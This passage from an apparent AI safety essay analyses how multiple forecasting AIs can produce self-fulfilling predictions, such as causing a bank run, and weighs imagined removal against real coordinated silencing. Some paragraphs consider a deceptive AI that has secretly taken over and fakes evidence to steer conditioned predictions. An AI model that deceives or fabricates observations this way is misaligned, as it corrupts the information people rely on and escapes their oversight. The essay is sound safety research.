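| Similar models too | Trading programs and other AI systems | 15% | Nobody can get a forecast from a comparable AI |
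| All AI | Human forecasters and rumors | 10%, if nothing else changes | The economy runs without AI |

Removing one query is the smallest change, but users can get around it by rewording the question. Removing a whole version stops this, but the 30 percent in the table is probably too low, because people who lose one forecaster look for another. If half of the removed version's influence passes to the sources that remain, the chance of a run is 40 percent, the same as when only one answer is missing. Removing all versions helps, especially if users would otherwise fall back on last year's software, but it doesn't undo what earlier versions have already done to the bank unless the query also changes the past.

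"Similar models" is the hardest scope to define. Rivals' forecasts may agree closely with the Predictor's, but similarity and the ability to predict both come in degrees. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that self-fulfilling prophecies don't require an advanced oracle, or even a machine. Automated trading can cause a flash crash, and human speculators can cause an asset bubble. Any line between oracles and everything else will probably remove some harmless systems and leave in some that matter.

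In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the world a model is asked to imagine should probably contain no powerful AI at all. They first consider a world in which people have predictive models but ignore them. This would be strange behavior, so a model asked to imagine it might infer a strange cause, such as a deceptive AI that has already taken over. It would be more natural for people to commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. But another model could still predict the ignored output, and people could read that prediction instead.

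They suggest describing events that would have held AI back, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing power or a long loss of interest in AI. They also consider a nuclear war that enough AI safety researchers survive to continue their work. A rarer event might exclude AI more reliably, but it can't be too rare, because the models they discuss can condition only on observations, which a sufficiently capable hostile AI could fake.

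Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden AI already exists and would fake whatever evidence the query mentions. If the query describes a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of really happening, the model should give the hidden AI a probability of 9 percent after seeing the evidence. If the disaster's chance is 1 in 100,000, that probability rises to 91 percent, and a query meant to exclude AI would mostly produce predictions about a world that an AI controls.

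A Scientist AI has two advantages here. Its queries can state that something is true, not just describe the evidence for it. It can also suppose an intervention on its own answers, which gives it no reason to look for a hidden cause. But the 2026 framework requires training only for interventions on the system's own deployed answers. A rival's forecast is an ordinary event in the framework, so the developers would have to extend the training to cover it.

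Removing all AI also changes the bank, because the bank and the companies that borrow from it may use AI to detect fraud or manage cash. Without those systems, the chance of a run might be 6 percent or 20 percent for reasons unrelated to forecasts. For the supervisor's question, it seems better to choose the scope by subject, removing every AI forecast about this bank's safety that depositors could see, whoever produced it, and leaving the fraud detection in place. This scope doesn't match any single row of the table, since it includes a distant rival's forecast of a run but not the current version's forecast of the weather. Somebody still has to decide whether a forecast about the cash machines counts as one about the bank's safety.

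### Silencing forecasters for real

So far, the instances have been removed only hypothetically, within a question, so they can all keep answering. The alternative is to actually silence them, as a counterfactual oracle design does by erasing answers.

Suppose five developers each run an oracle, and each erases 1 percent of its answers at random. If they choose which answers to erase independently, the chance that all five answers about a given bank are missing is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If they share one random draw, so that all five erase their answers to the same questions, the chance is 1 percent. Each developer erases 1 percent of its answers either way.

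A shared draw produces far more evidence than separate draws. With 1,000 banks and one forecast per bank each month, a shared draw would silence all five oracles on about ten banks a month, or 120 times a year. If the true chance of a run without forecasts were 10 percent, the developers could estimate it from a year of these silences to within about 3 percentage points (one standard error). With separate draws, they would wait more than 800,000 years on average for the first complete silence. To get as many complete silences as with a shared draw, each developer would have to erase about 40 percent of its answers. If four developers share a draw and the fifth uses its own, complete silences are a hundred times rarer than if all five share.

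A shared draw has to apply to a subject and a period, such as a particular bank in March. If it applies only to the exact wording of a question, users can reword the question and get the missing answer.

A single developer can arrange this for its own products by having every Scaffold use the same random number. The credit union's old software would need an update to do so. Competing developers could agree on a list of subjects and use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times, without exchanging code or forecasts. If the number for a bank fell in the lowest 1 percent of possible values, none of them would publish a forecast about that bank that month.

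It would be difficult to make developers keep to the agreement, because any developer who kept answering during a silence would gain worried depositors as customers. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing to withhold a product at the same time. A financial regulator seems better placed than an industry body to run the scheme, since it already supervises the banks and could legally require large publishers to stay silent.

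Bans on publishing opinion polls are a partial precedent. Italy's ban covers the last 15 days before an election and applies to all pollsters at once. France has a shorter ban, but Belgian and Swiss news sites have published French exit polls before voting ended. Forecasts about a bank would leak in the same way from foreign developers and from anyone running a downloaded model at home.

A shared draw also creates a single point of failure, because whoever controls the random number can block all forecasts about a bank of their choice. Withholding forecasts can also be dangerous. In the blackout example, the chance of a blackout is 90 percent if nobody issues a warning. A regulator would have to exempt such subjects from the draw and accept having no real tests of what happens without forecasts about them. The harm measures proposed by Bengio and colleagues similarly assume that withholding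 an answer is the cautious option, and they say the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky.

Imagined removal has far fewer drawbacks than real silence. It can cover every question, it deprives nobody of a warning, and no rival has to agree to it. The developers still need to know roughly which other forecasters exist and how many people listen to them, so they might ask a regulator to keep a register. But nobody can directly check a prediction about an imagined removal, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that when counterfactual predictions can't be checked, training may favor imagined worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones. A few real silences on low-risk subjects could provide a check, and the developers could then put the same kind of query to the Predictor about subjects where real silence would be dangerous.

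Even this would test only a world in which AI forecasts are temporarily missing. Nobody can arrange a random sample of occasions on which AI is impossible, as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also notes. It argues that avoiding self-fulfilling answers among several oracles requires imagining a world where oracles do not and cannot exist, and that nobody currently knows how to train a system to do this.

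### Whether the answer is worth having

Heitzig's objection that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world applies fully here. Suppose a depositor has to decide whether to move her savings. In the linear model, the answer she would get under joint removal is a 10 percent chance of a run, but the actual chance is 50 percent when every self-consistent forecast is published.

As advice to the supervisor, 10 percent is the wrong number, but it can serve as a baseline. Doctors don't plan to treat patients with placebos, but they need a placebo group to find out what a drug does. A supervisor who knows both figures can see that forecasts account for 40 percentage points of the risk. She might then try to calm depositors instead of making the bank raise more capital.

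A baseline without AI is less useful where AI is part of the subject. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of research on making AI safe, which people might do well in a world without AI. But that world would not produce good policies for delaying the release of powerful AI, because it would have no powerful AI to release.

A compromise in the same post replaces the oracle with a simpler one that gives fixed probabilities, so that people in the imagined world don't look for another forecaster. In the linear model, the chance of a run would be 18 percent if every forecaster always published 10 percent, and 26 percent if they always published 20 percent. Each replacement gives a single answer that doesn't depend on the number of copies, and no loop can form, because the replacements don't react to anything. But the answer depends on the choice of replacement, and it includes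 the replacement's influence on depositors.

In an online discussion of the post, one participant proposed instead that the oracles exist but something like a law of nature prevents anyone from ever reading their predictions. People would then have no reason to build another oracle, since they couldn't read that one's predictions either. This changes less about our world than abolishing oracles does.

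Another objection is that the premise that AI forecasters have never existed contradicts the Predictor's dataset, which will be full of AI forecasts and news about AI companies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a similar example, in which a model with data up to 2022 receives a report of a nuclear war in 2020. The model might predict from an alternative past in which the war happened, as intended, but it might instead treat the report as fiction or infer that a deceptive AI has tampered with the record.

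The easiest solution is forward removal, which stops AI forecasts from today onward and leaves every record of past AI use unchanged. Someone who needs to remove past AI use as well could train a Predictor only on records from before AI forecasts became common. Hubinger and colleagues consider this option in *Conditioning Predictive Models* and find two drawbacks. It discards useful recent data, and the model's own existence is evidence that AI development continued. A model that took this evidence into account might make every imagined history lead to its own creation. A Predictor trained without a bank's recent balance sheets would also have little information about that bank.

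Perhaps the most practical alternative is to drop the imagined worlds and have the Scaffold release a self-consistent answer, chosen by audited criteria. Besides predicted harm, Bengio and colleagues accept criteria such as calibration on the fixed dataset, results on a fixed set of tests, and how closely an answer satisfies the consistency condition. For the newspaper's bank, the Scaffold could pick 10 percent over 60 or 90. The forecast would be accurate and the bank would probably survive.

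This approach is better than joint removal for a figure that people will act on as printed, but it doesn't show whether anyone should print a figure at all. The linear model has only one self-consistent answer, 50 percent, so the criteria can't lead to a different one. That forecast would be perfectly accurate, but publishing it everywhere would make a run five times as likely.

To discover this, the Scaffold has to compare publishing with withholding, and the result depends on how many copies it assumes withhold their answers. When ten copies publish a 50 percent chance of a run, withholding one answer lowers the chance to 46 percent, a difference of 0.16 in log-odds. Withholding all ten lowers it to 10 percent, a difference of 2.2. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore stop the copies from publishing only if the Scaffold considered withholding all ten answers. The whole-deployment measure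 uses both methods, subtracting the log-odds with all copies removed together from the log-odds with self-consistent answers.

Choosing among self-consistent answers also requires coordination. Suppose the newspaper's Scaffold picks 10 percent because it is the least alarming answer, while the radio station's Scaffold, whose developer uses a different criterion, picks 90. Each figure would be correct if both outlets printed it. But if depositors respond to the average of 50, the chance of a run is 47.6 percent, and both outlets are wrong by about 40 points. The developers would have to agree on a criterion, or at least let one Scaffold choose for both, which takes much the same cooperation as sharing a random draw.
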